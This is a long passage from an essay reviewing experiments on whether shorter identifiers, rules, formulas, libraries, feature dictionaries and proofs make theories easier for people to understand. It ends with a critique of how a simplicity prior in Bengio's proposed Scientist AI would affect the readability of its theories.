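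In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019) asked 72 professional C# developers to find a mistake in each of six 15-line functions. The variable names were whole words such as `request`, abbreviations such as `rqs`, or single letters unrelated to the meaning. Comments at the top explained what every variable stood for, so all the versions contained the same information. Half of the functions had a mistake in the logic, and the other half had a syntax error such as a missing semicolon.

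Developers found logic mistakes about 19% faster when the names in the code were words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. Abbreviations were no better than single letters. The naming style made no clear difference to how fast developers found syntax errors such as missing semicolons, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is about. So the advantage probably came from the meaning of the words. For example, a developer can see the mistake in `password == user` but not in `b == a`.

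The researchers tracked where developers were looking by showing them only seven lines at a time. When the variables were single letters, developers went back to the comments more often, presumably because they had forgotten what the letters meant. The developers were asked to find the faulty line, but they also had to keep track of what each term referred to, and the longer names helped them do that. Writing `request` instead of `a` adds six characters at every use, and a character count measures this extra length but not how much the longer name helps the reader.

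The effect is modest by psychologists' standards, and it depends on the names being accurate. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, by Schankin, Berger and colleagues, extended the comparison to longer names made of several words, and the more descriptive names helped again. But few researchers have run such experiments. In March 2026 the software engineering blog Shape of Code still described variable naming as dominated by opinion and habit, with almost no experimental evidence. It also noted that longer names take more time to read, so their extra information has to be worth that time.

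### Where the seconds go in a list of rules

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of length slow readers down. They wrote explanations by hand and varied one aspect at a time. The explanations were lists of if-then rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. Some recommended food for aliens and others recommended medicines, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For example, a rule might be that if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy or calm, the alien wants dairy or vegetables.

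The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, excluding the rest mainly because they had failed the practice questions. Participants made a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the verdict on a recommendation. The first two tasks test whether people can predict an output, and the third tests whether they can say what a change would do. The table gives the average extra time for a correct answer.

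| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more concept (a combination of conditions used repeatedly) | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Giving the concepts names instead of writing them out each time | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Repeating the same conditions in more lines had no reliable effect, although a compressor would remove such repetition. The effect of extra lines was statistically clear in only one of the two settings, while the effects of new concepts and of naming them were clear in both.

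Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a change than to make a recommendation, and they got more of those questions wrong. But none of the differences between explanations significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and had excluded from the analysis anyone who could not do the practice questions. With harder material or a strict time limit, some of the difficulty that slowed participants down might have caused mistakes instead.

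The researchers had expected names to save time and were surprised that they slowed readers down. This result also seems to conflict with the advantage of whole words in code and with the way Mathlib's names help its readers. A difference between the experiments probably explains the conflict.

Developers already knew what the word "request" meant, but the names in the alien rules stood for combinations of conditions that participants had never met. Each question concerned a new alien, and every answer required all of the concepts. Participants had to learn each name and then used it only once or twice. A mathematician learns the word "limit" once, uses it for years, and can often skip the definition. Lage and colleagues measured the effort that a new name requires, but their design gave participants little chance to save effort by reusing it.

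Other experiments have compared whole models. In 2011 Huysmans and colleagues tested people on decision tables, decision trees and rules for credit scoring. According to the summary in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), people working with larger models answered less accurately, took longer and felt less confident, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues later found a clear link between the size of decision trees and the difficulty of using them. Huysmans's participants also preferred tables and answered more accurately with them. A table and a tree can contain the same rules, so layout must matter as well as size.

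### Finding a rule plausible and using it correctly

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often call interpretability. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The rule is comprehensible because anyone can apply it perfectly, but it is implausible because there is no good reason to believe it.

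Researchers tested plausibility by showing 258 online workers pairs of rules that a computer had learned from data. The rules in a pair applied to similar numbers of cases but usually differed in length. One rule said that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The longer rule paired with it required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The workers made 1,002 judgments about 158 pairs, which covered mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities.

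People tended to prefer the longer rules for mushrooms and cities, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.20 between length and plausibility. For traffic and films the correlations were close to zero. People did not clearly prefer the shorter rules on any topic. Some of the preference for longer rules may have come from reading "and" as "or", as in a party for "friends and colleagues", which is also open to people who are only one of the two. When the researchers screened out participants who misread "and" in this way, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

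Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in an experiment that detail can persuade people. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them (85%) thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description fit Linda better, even though it also made it less probable.

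People can also overlook how much evidence supports a rule. In another experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues, workers compared pairs of rules about films and saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a longer one was right for 29 of 55 (53%). One more or one fewer correct film would change the second percentage by almost two points, so the difference between the rules means very little. Yet across the pairs, workers favoured rules with higher percentages, and the number of films had no measurable effect on their preferences.

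Some of the apparent disagreement about length comes from mixing up how well people use models with their opinions of them. Huysmans and colleagues measured how well people used models. When Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which models they found more understandable, the students chose larger ones for data about labour, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Doctors in a 1993 study by Kononenko rejected a computer's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis. People who know a subject may want to see the factors they consider important, but this preference doesn't show whether they would make better predictions with the longer model.

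Longer explanations can also increase trust without increasing scrutiny. Lage and colleagues cite work by Bussone and others on clinical decision support, in which very detailed explanations made people trust the system more and rely on it too much. With short explanations or none, people relied on it less but also trusted it less. In another clinical experiment, reported in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants took an average of 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and images. They spent no more time when the explanation was wrong than when it was right.

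### When reading a learned theory makes people worse

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning: people should perform better after reading what the machine has learned. Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration of this in 2018. People who read a logic program that a machine had learned from examples classified new cases better than people who had only the examples. The experiment was also one of the few to test whether readers know what a theory's terms refer to, because the researchers recorded whether readers could recognise what a defined term meant and give it a suitable name.

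Some learned theories have the opposite effect. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, studied noughts and crosses and a disguised version called the Island Game, in which players win by controlling all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose the best move in 15 positions, practised on nine more, and then faced another 15. Everyone learned which practice moves were right, but only one group also received explanations, in words and pictures, taken from a machine-learned program. The effect of the explanations is the difference in accuracy between the groups.

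Two programs for winning at noughts and crosses illustrate what can make a theory hard to use. The first contains only the rules for legal moves and for winning. To win in two moves, it searches for a move after which the opponent cannot win immediately and the player can win next turn, whatever the opponent does. The second program also defines a pair as two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. It searches for a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none.

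Suppose X holds the centre and the top-left corner, O holds the top-middle square and the bottom-right corner, and X is considering middle-left. With the first rule, a reader has to imagine each of O's four possible replies and look for a winning answer to each. With the second, the reader sees that X would have pairs in the left column and the middle row and O would have none, so the move wins. The second program is longer, using eight clauses instead of six to cover wins in up to three moves, but it is easier to carry out.

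Ai and colleagues propose two limits on a helpful theory. One applies to learning it. If a program has n clauses, each following one of m patterns with at most j conditions, and there are p names to fill the slots, the number of possible programs is about

$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

They conjecture that an explanation does harm when this number is too large for the people reading it. The logarithm of this number is a description length. If there are four patterns, eight names and two conditions per clause, each clause takes 2 + 9 = 11 bits.

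The other limit applies to using the theory. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols in everything a reader must evaluate while answering a question. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, and working out one legal move from a given position counts as 34. They expect a theory to help only if this total is sufficiently below the total for solving the problem with the fewest possible concepts. Adding the concept of a pair increases p, which makes the theory harder to learn, but greatly reduces the work of applying it.

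The results supported both limits. People who received explanations within the limits did significantly better than those who learned alone, and people who received explanations outside them did significantly worse. Ai and colleagues conclude that a theory helps only if it is both short and simple to execute. This is the most direct evidence that description length matters to readers but isn't the only thing that does. The limit on learning varies between groups of people, so we can't predict from these experiments where it will fall for a new theory or audience.

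### From small tasks to scientific theories

All of these readers had seconds or minutes to spend on material that fitted on a screen. The figures for the alien rules can't be extrapolated to Mathlib, because people had to use every concept in the alien rules, whereas a reader of Mathlib can follow `infinitesimal_zero` from four lines. At six seconds an entry, extrapolating would imply that a reader needs a month without sleep to answer one question. None of these experiments measured how quickly people found the relevant part of a long theory, so we can learn very little from them about navigability.

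The burden of new terms would probably also look different over a longer period. Scientists spend years learning the vocabulary of their field, and each term then saves them effort many times over. An unfamiliar theory from an AI system might still be as hard for them as the alien passages were for their readers, at least at first. How long that difficulty would last depends on how many new concepts the theory has and how often each one recurs.

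Other findings are more likely to carry over. Scientists also have limited working memory, and the tone experiments suggest that structure matters more when the material exceeds that limit. Complexity had no effect on memory for six tones and a very large effect for 16. The work of carrying out a rule probably matters at least as much for a scientific theory as for a board game, because a theory usually has longer chains of consequences. The experiments on plausibility give no reason to expect a theory's persuasiveness to become a better guide to its usefulness as the theory grows.

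A more direct test would give comparable groups of scientists the same unfamiliar theory in two versions, one as short as possible and the other with lemmas, names and summaries. After several weeks of study, both groups would predict outputs and the effects of changes, find relevant passages and identify what the terms refer to. The longer version might well be slower to learn but faster to use, so the better choice would then depend on how many questions the readers needed to answer.

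## What happens when machines are made to produce short explanations

Many machine-learning researchers make their systems produce short explanations in the hope that people will find them easier to understand. Some have then evaluated the effect of this brevity, sometimes by asking people but more often by using a language model or a formula.

### Formulas that trade size against fit

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. A program combines numbers, variables and operations into candidate formulas and keeps the ones that work best. Longer formulas can usually fit better, so many programs report a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. It shows the most accurate formula found at each length, leaving out any that is less accurate than a shorter one.

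A pendulum, for example, takes longer to make a wide swing than a narrow one. For a pendulum released at an angle of θ radians, these formulas estimate the ratio of each swing's duration to that of a very small swing. A formula's size is the total count of its numbers, variables and operations.

| Formula | Size | Error for a release at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.3% |
| 1 + θ²/16 | 7 | 2.2% |
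| 1/√cos(θ/2) | 7 | 0.75% |
| 1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 | 15 | 0.37% |

The curve would leave out 1 + θ²/16 because 1/√cos(θ/2) is the same size and about three times as accurate. But 1 + θ²/16 makes it easy to tell how changing the angle would affect the time. Doubling the angle quadruples the extra time, which is hard to see from the square root of a cosine.

Researchers commonly treat size as a measure of how interpretable a formula is. *GENSR* (2026) counts the tokens in a formula, and *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) counts the nodes in its expression tree, as the table above does. Both therefore judge interpretability by calculation. Limiting size does prevent one kind of unreadable result. According to *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023), when the program AI Feynman 2.0 failed to find the exact law behind some data, its answers averaged 147 symbols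 and 18 free constants. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) reports that several methods still fit well only by using large formulas, which often missed the true structure.

Scientists who use these programs may want more than a short formula that fits. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) describes how researchers ran a program called PySR 25 times and chose among the formulas it produced for the results of heavy-ion collisions. They rejected any formula that became infinite within the range of their data, and they favoured relationships that depended less on chance in the search.

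### Asking people about the formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used an online survey to study what makes a formula hard to use, collecting 2,672 answers from 334 respondents. For half of the questions, respondents had to give a formula's output or its graph. In one, they had to give the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (the answer is −41). The other half were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays within bounds.

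The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted an equation to the result:

$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2s - 0.5o - 3.4f - 4.5c$$

Here s is the size of the formula, o is the number of operations, f is the number of those operations that are sines, cosines, roots or powers rather than ordinary arithmetic, and c is the number of times one of these acts directly on another. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points. Taking the cosine of the whole formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the formula was already a square root. The two pendulum formulas of size 7 score about 76 and 64 when θ² is counted as θ times θ, and the trade-off curve leaves out the one with the higher score.

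This is direct evidence from people that size alone is a poor guide, at least for small formulas. But the equation accounts for only about half of the variation in scores. Longer formulas also tend to contain more operations, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of length from that of the number of operations.

Virgolin and colleagues then used their equation, instead of small size, as a goal for a symbolic regression program. Across 13 datasets, the program's formulas were at least as accurate as those from the usual method at comparable points on the trade-off curve. The researchers call these formulas "arguably more interpretable", but they measured interpretability with the equation rather than by asking people. A follow-up, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), uses people's feedback during the search. Users assess formulas, especially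 those whose interpretability the program predicts with the least certainty, and the program learns from their answers what each user finds interpretable.

*Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which, in one part, programs had to produce formulas to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State. M. S. Majumder, an infectious-disease expert and one of the paper's authors, rated each program's best formulas from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The final score combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity. The organisers wanted a realistic test because they regard interpretability as subjective and dependent on expertise. But one person's trust is weak evidence, and it's closer to what Fürnkranz and colleagues call plausibility than to comprehensibility.

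### Libraries of reusable functions

A program that solves many problems can shorten its solutions by giving repeated parts a single definition. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, alternated between solving programming tasks and searching the solutions for recurring fragments. It turned those fragments into functions and added them to a library for later tasks. Running it on a single type of task took more than two months of processor time. The libraries could be hard to read for people who didn't know both the subject and lambda calculus, a notation in which functions have no names.

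Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, addressed both problems. In their system, a language model proposes many of the solutions, and a fast compression program called Stitch looks for the function f that minimises

$$|f| + \sum_{\pi}|\text{rewrite}_f(\pi)|$$

A function's score is its own length plus the total length of all the solutions after Stitch rewrites them to use it, much like the two-part sum in minimum description length. A language model then looks at examples of how the solutions use each function and writes a name and a short description for it.

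In a set of text-editing tasks, many solutions contained `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`. Stitch replaced this expression with a function called `fn_42`, and the language model renamed the function `vowel_regex`. A consonant could then be written as `(not vowel_regex)`. Ruthenis hopes compression will produce reusable concepts like this one, but compression alone left it with a name that doesn't indicate its meaning.

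Grand and colleagues tested the libraries on new tasks, using both a language model and a search program that tries combinations of functions without using language. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over three runs.

| Solver and library | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
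| Language model, named and described functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Search program, no library | 22.0 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| Search program, unnamed functions | 50.7 | 93.9 | 30.6 |

Compression helped the search program a lot, because shorter programs are faster to find. But it made the language model worse at editing text and probably at drawing. Language models, like human programmers, use names as clues to what a function does. Adding names and descriptions recovered 9.7 of the 22.9 points lost on text editing and most of the small loss on scenes, but none of the loss on drawing. The results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

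Some of the drawing functions had unhelpful documentation. Two functions that draw polygons had names that described the loop inside them instead of the polygon, and one description misstated how the side length changes. The complete system, which combines the language model, the search program and a documented library, still had the highest average in all three areas.

Grand and colleagues expect the names to help people too, but the solvers in these tests were machines. The results agree with the experiments in which programmers found mistakes faster when variables had meaningful names. The results also show that a shorter description can help one reader and hinder another, even when both have the same library and tasks.

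### Laws of simulated worlds

More recent systems write theories of whole environments. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces OneLife, a system that learns the rules of a survival game from a single unguided attempt at playing it. OneLife writes the rules as small Python programs called laws, each with a condition and an effect. For example, `MineStoneLaw` applies when the player is facing stone, has a pickaxe and chooses the action "Do". Its effect is that the player gains one stone and the stone in front turns to grass.

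Anyone who knows a little Python can find and understand this law. Predicting what the game will do is harder, because laws can conflict. For example, one law makes skeletons wander at random, while another makes them stand still. OneLife gives each law a weight and combines the predictions of all the laws that apply, so a reader who wants to predict the game needs the weights as well as the laws. In tests with seven to eleven candidate states, the model gave the true next state the highest probability 18.7% of the time, compared with 13.0% without the learned weights. Khan and colleagues want people to be able to read, edit and verify such models, but these scores are calculated by a formula and measure only how well the model predicts.

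*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores AI systems on their explanations as well as their predictions. It contains 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as invisible particles or a force that regularly switches between attraction and repulsion. A system has up to 16 rounds to place test particles and watch how they move. It must then submit a short explanation in words and a Python program with no more than five adjustable numbers, though brevity earns no marks. A formula measures how well the program predicts the paths of new particles, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation against a rubric that people wrote for that world.

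Of the eleven AI systems tested, GPT-5.5 predicted most accurately, with a typical error of 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had the highest average explanation score, but only by 0.61 to 0.59, which is within the margin of error, so the averages are weak evidence that the best predictor is not the best explainer. Better evidence is that GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling after the fourth round of experiments, while its explanations did not significantly improve. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as settling on a law early and then adjusting the numbers in it.

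The judge's marks also have to be interpreted with care. In one world, the model Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square law that predicted new paths almost perfectly, but its explanation got only 5 out of 10. The judge objected that the force came from a "fractional Laplacian", a less familiar mathematical operator, and should weaken more slowly with distance. Yet in two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian with exponent one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a coefficient of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Wiemann and colleagues give the same coefficient for this world, and Qwen3.5 estimated it at 0.16. The short law was therefore probably correct, and it lost marks for leaving out the operator. Someone could use the law to predict a path without knowing about the operator, though a physicist might want to know about it.

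Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 analyse the failed runs, and it attributed five of its own failures to code that did not match a correct explanation. In one of these, the program had the right form for a force that fades quickly with distance, but it left out an adjustable number for the force's strength. When the benchmark fitted the program to the data, the number that controlled the range fell from 0.5 to 0.275, which compensated for the missing one. Someone who read only the explanation would have had an accurate idea of the world but a mistaken idea of what the program would predict.

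Newer models have not made this kind of discovery easy. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether reports identified altered physical laws correctly and whether the evidence supported them. GPT-6-Astra did best, meeting both standards in 16.7% of cases. Claude Opus 5 identified the laws correctly in 16.7% of cases, but the judge found that its evidence never supported them. In both benchmarks, the judge checks whether an explanation is correct, not whether a person can use it.

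### Features inside a neural network

Researchers have to extract a neural network's theory of its data because it isn't written down. As a network processes a piece of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something people recognise, such as a topic or a part of speech. They often use sparsity, meaning a small number of active features, as a substitute for human ratings, which are slow to collect and can't be used directly in training.

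Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, pointed out that this substitute has an absurd extreme. With a big enough dictionary, every possible input can have its own feature. Only one feature is ever active, but the dictionary is just a list of inputs. They proposed counting bits instead. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits to state, the description takes at most about

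$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, because the sender must say which features are active as well as how strongly. For GPT-2, an early language model, a typical autoencoder has 65 active features out of 25,000. At seven bits each, that comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits for each token (a word or part of a word). Sending the 768 original activations takes 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with one feature per possible 128-token input, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but their equation gives only about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder is still the shortest, though the comparison is generous to it because it loses some of the information in the activations. None of these totals includes the dictionary itself, which in the extreme case would be far too large to write down.

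Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those that reproduced the images equally well. The sparsest autoencoder's features looked like whole digits from the training data, and the least sparse one's looked like small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which could be part of several digits. The researchers used a formula to select this autoencoder, but the finding that its features made the most sense was their own judgment.

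Minimising description length can also keep an autoencoder from learning needless features. Suppose "blue" and "ball" each apply to 10% of inputs, independently of each other. With one feature for each, an average of 0.20 features are active per input, and specifying which ones takes 0.938 bits. Adding a separate feature for "blue ball" makes the autoencoder sparser, with an average of 0.19 active features, but lengthens the description to 0.954 bits. If instead 90% of balls were blue and 90% of blue things were balls, the separate feature would shorten the description to about 0.6 bits. The extra feature increases sparsity in both cases but shortens the description only in the second, where the combination is common.

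A short description could still be impossible to read if the meaning of each feature depended on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore added a requirement called independent additivity, which says that the explanation of several features together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. "Big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine in this way. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could learn how every pair interacts. A more complicated decoder might use such interactions to save bits, but readers could no longer understand one feature at a time. The requirement is close to navigability. These researchers equate interpretability with compression, so the fact that they had to add it is good evidence that brevity is not enough.

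Later work has tested features more directly, though often still without readers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a widely used score in which a language model sees examples of text that activate a feature, writes a description, and then predicts which new texts will activate it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared image features with concepts that people had labelled, and used a formula to score the results. They used pairs of images that differ in one attribute to check whether the matching feature changed too. Dictionaries of moderate size did best, and larger ones could do worse. This fits the earlier finding about pen strokes, although it doesn't show that the dictionary with the shortest description would be the best.

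### Proof length as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of proofs to measure how well researchers understand small networks. The researchers trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They proved that each network would be right at least a certain proportion of the time. One way to prove this is to try all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which takes a lot of computing but no understanding of the network. To write a shorter proof, the researchers had to justify skipping some of those inputs.

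By studying the weights, the researchers found that each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies whichever number gets the most attention. They used different amounts of this knowledge in 102 kinds of proof, including these four:

| Method of proof | Computing steps | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
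| Analyse the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use how attention depends on the numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The number of steps is a proxy for the proof's length. The unexplained dimensions are the values someone would still have to observe after accepting the proof's assumptions. A proof that tries every input leaves 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions, one for each combination of an input and a possible answer.

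Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues call a "suggestive correlation". But the shorter proofs guaranteed less. A very short proof can show that a network's accuracy is at least zero, so a proof's length means little unless we also consider how much it guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the proof's simplified account of the network matched the network more closely.

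The correlation supports a link between understanding and brevity, but mostly in one direction, because the researchers studied the networks first and then used what they had learned to shorten the proofs. It doesn't follow that someone who read a short proof would understand the network. Gross and colleagues learned some details from their proofs, such as that one pathway hardly depends on the last number in the input, but they report no qualitatively new insights. They also used formulas to measure both length and understanding, so the correlation doesn't involve readers.

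Small errors were another obstacle. When the researchers couldn't explain why errors in different parts of a network cancel out, they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which could make the guarantee useless. Some networks may have no short explanation for why their errors stay small.

Researchers have since written compact proofs for networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave stronger guarantees for these networks too. Larger models are difficult mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

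The theoretical paper *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (May 2026) aims to minimise description length while also requiring that explanations of a network's parts combine into an explanation of the whole. It acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power, and so are a poor model of human readers.

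## Whether Scientist AI's preference for compact theories makes them comprehensible

Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to shape Scientist AI's theories, along with a prior that favours short theories and a rule about the form theories take. Each could make the theories easier for a reader to understand, but brevity and limited computing power sometimes favour different theories.

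### How the argument runs

The theories in Scientist AI's world model are logical statements, in natural or formal language, that are linked into causal models. A causal model specifies which statements are direct causes of which others. A well-known example, in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, links five statements about a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone turns on a sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

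The simplicity prior that Bengio and colleagues propose sets no limit on a theory's length, so a long theory can still be the most probable if it fits the data much better than its rivals.

The system usually lacks the computing power to calculate exactly how probable the data are under a theory, because it would have to add up every possibility that the theory and the data leave open, so it uses the inference machine, a neural network, to estimate this probability. If a theory's consequences are too hard for the network to work out, the estimate will probably be too low and the system will give the theory less weight. Theories whose consequences take less computation to work out have an advantage, even though nobody added a separate penalty for those that take more.

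Bengio and colleagues expect compact theories to be interpretable by analogy with science, where explanations are often concise causal mechanisms written in words or mathematics. The analogy is reasonable but incomplete. Scientists also write for colleagues and students, who complain when they can't follow, while neither Scientist AI's prior nor its estimate of how well a theory fits the data depends on whether a reader can understand the theory.

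### What brevity contributes

A preference for short theories favours causal models with few arrows. Suppose each statement about the pavement is either true or false, so that "season" becomes "it is the rainy season". The model then needs one probability for the season, two each for the sprinkler and the rain, four for wetness (one for each combination of sprinkler and rain) and two for slipperiness, or 11 in total. If every statement depended directly on all the earlier ones, the model would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. At eight bits per number, the 20 extra numbers add 160 bits. If both models fit the data equally well, the sparse one gets 2¹⁶⁰ times the weight.

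Someone who wants to know what makes the pavement slippery only has to look at wetness, so in this case the theory that takes fewer bits is also easier to navigate.

Brevity can also favour hidden causes. Describing every combination of ten symptoms takes 1,023 probabilities. If flu causes all ten and nothing else connects them, 21 are enough, one for flu and two for each symptom. Doctors find such causes useful for much the same reason.

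However, a small number of direct causes doesn't make distant effects easy to predict. Rule 30 is a very sparse causal model, since each cell has only three direct causes, but its distant effects are still hard to predict. Sparsity also doesn't keep each mechanism simple. Bengio and colleagues allow for some mechanisms that only a complex numerical formula can specify.

Redundancy is where brevity works against readers. Suppose that a second version of the pavement theory adds this sentence:

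```
If the pavement is dry, then it has probably not rained today.
```

Like the lemmas about the ladder, the sentence adds no new predictions, but it saves readers a calculation from effect back to cause. It has 62 characters, or about 500 bits at eight bits a character, so adding it divides the theory's prior by 2⁵⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to argue that the prior will suppress theories containing hidden goals, because instructions for pursuing a goal make a theory longer. But the prior applies the same penalty to a sentence of equal length that helps readers understand the theory.

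Collecting more data doesn't make the preferred theories easier to understand. An additional causal mechanism can offset the penalty for its length by improving the theory's predictions. With 10,000 observations, a 500-bit mechanism does so if it makes each observation about 3.5% more probable; with a million, 0.035% is enough. A 500-bit sentence that merely follows from the rest of the theory doesn't make any observation more probable, so under exact inference its penalty remains a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ however much data arrives. The theories preferred after a large body of data may therefore be very long, with almost none of their length devoted to helping a reader.

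### Writing a guide afterwards

A defender of the proposal could answer that the prior doesn't have to determine the wording. Once the world model has converged on a theory, a separate process could write a reader's guide to it, with lemmas, examples and summaries. The prior depends on the bits *needed* to express a theory, so two texts with the same content could count as one theory, and the factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ would disappear.

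This is a good answer to the calculation, but it requires dropping part of the original argument. If the prior assigns the same probability to a helpful text and a terse one, the guide, rather than a preference for compactness, would be the reason people can read the text they get.

Scientist AI is supposed to generate explanations for its answers, and Bengio and colleagues want to measure an explanation's coherence by the probability that all of its statements are true together. Suppose the first of two statements has a probability of 0.9 and the second has a probability of 0.8 if the first is true. Their joint probability is 0.72. A third statement that follows from these two has a probability of 1 given them, so adding it leaves the total at 0.72. This measure therefore doesn't penalize helpful redundancy. Users could also get more of it by asking follow-up questions.

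But useless redundancy goes unpenalized too, so the system needs a way to distinguish it from the useful kind. For explanations that the system generates while answering a question, Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective that favors short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the network's own prediction. A step that helps only a human reader would be penalized under that objective, because it would add length without reducing the network's uncertainty.

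Developers could instead train the guide-writing process on readers' reactions. Training on ratings could reward explanations for seeming plausible, but Scientist AI is supposed to explain the world, not please people. Training on tests of whether readers can use the theory would be better but much slower, and the 2025 proposal doesn't include such tests.

### Choosing a language that suits readers

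Another possible answer is to choose a language that gives familiar terms short codes. "Photosynthesis" takes 112 bits when spelled out at eight bits a letter, but only 16 with a codebook of 65,536 familiar terms. A new concept would still need a definition, so the prior would favour theories built from concepts that readers already have. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

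This is probably the best way to make brevity serve readers. In the staircase light example, the theory that people use every day was the short one only in the language that had a symbol for it. But the benefit depends on whether the people who compile the codebook know what its intended readers understand, since a codebook for chemists would not suit economists.

A better language also wouldn't be enough to keep the sentence about the dry pavement in the theory. Even if an efficient code shortened it from 500 bits to 50, the prior would still penalise a theory that included it by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. The designers could require every theory to include a summary, but the prior would then favour the shortest summary that met the requirement, which might not be one that anybody wanted to read.

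### What limited computing power contributes

The computing penalty is more likely to make theories usable. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with quantum physics. Its equations are short and very general, but nobody can use them directly to predict the properties of a particular molecule. Simulations based on them work for small systems but require too much computation for large ones. Chemical theories are less general and less accurate, but their approximations make the calculations feasible. For large enough molecules, the system would come to rely more on chemistry than on the original equations. For living things, it would use biology, which predicts more abstract properties and doesn't describe the full quantum state.

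Some invented figures show how this could happen. The data are measurements of large molecules.

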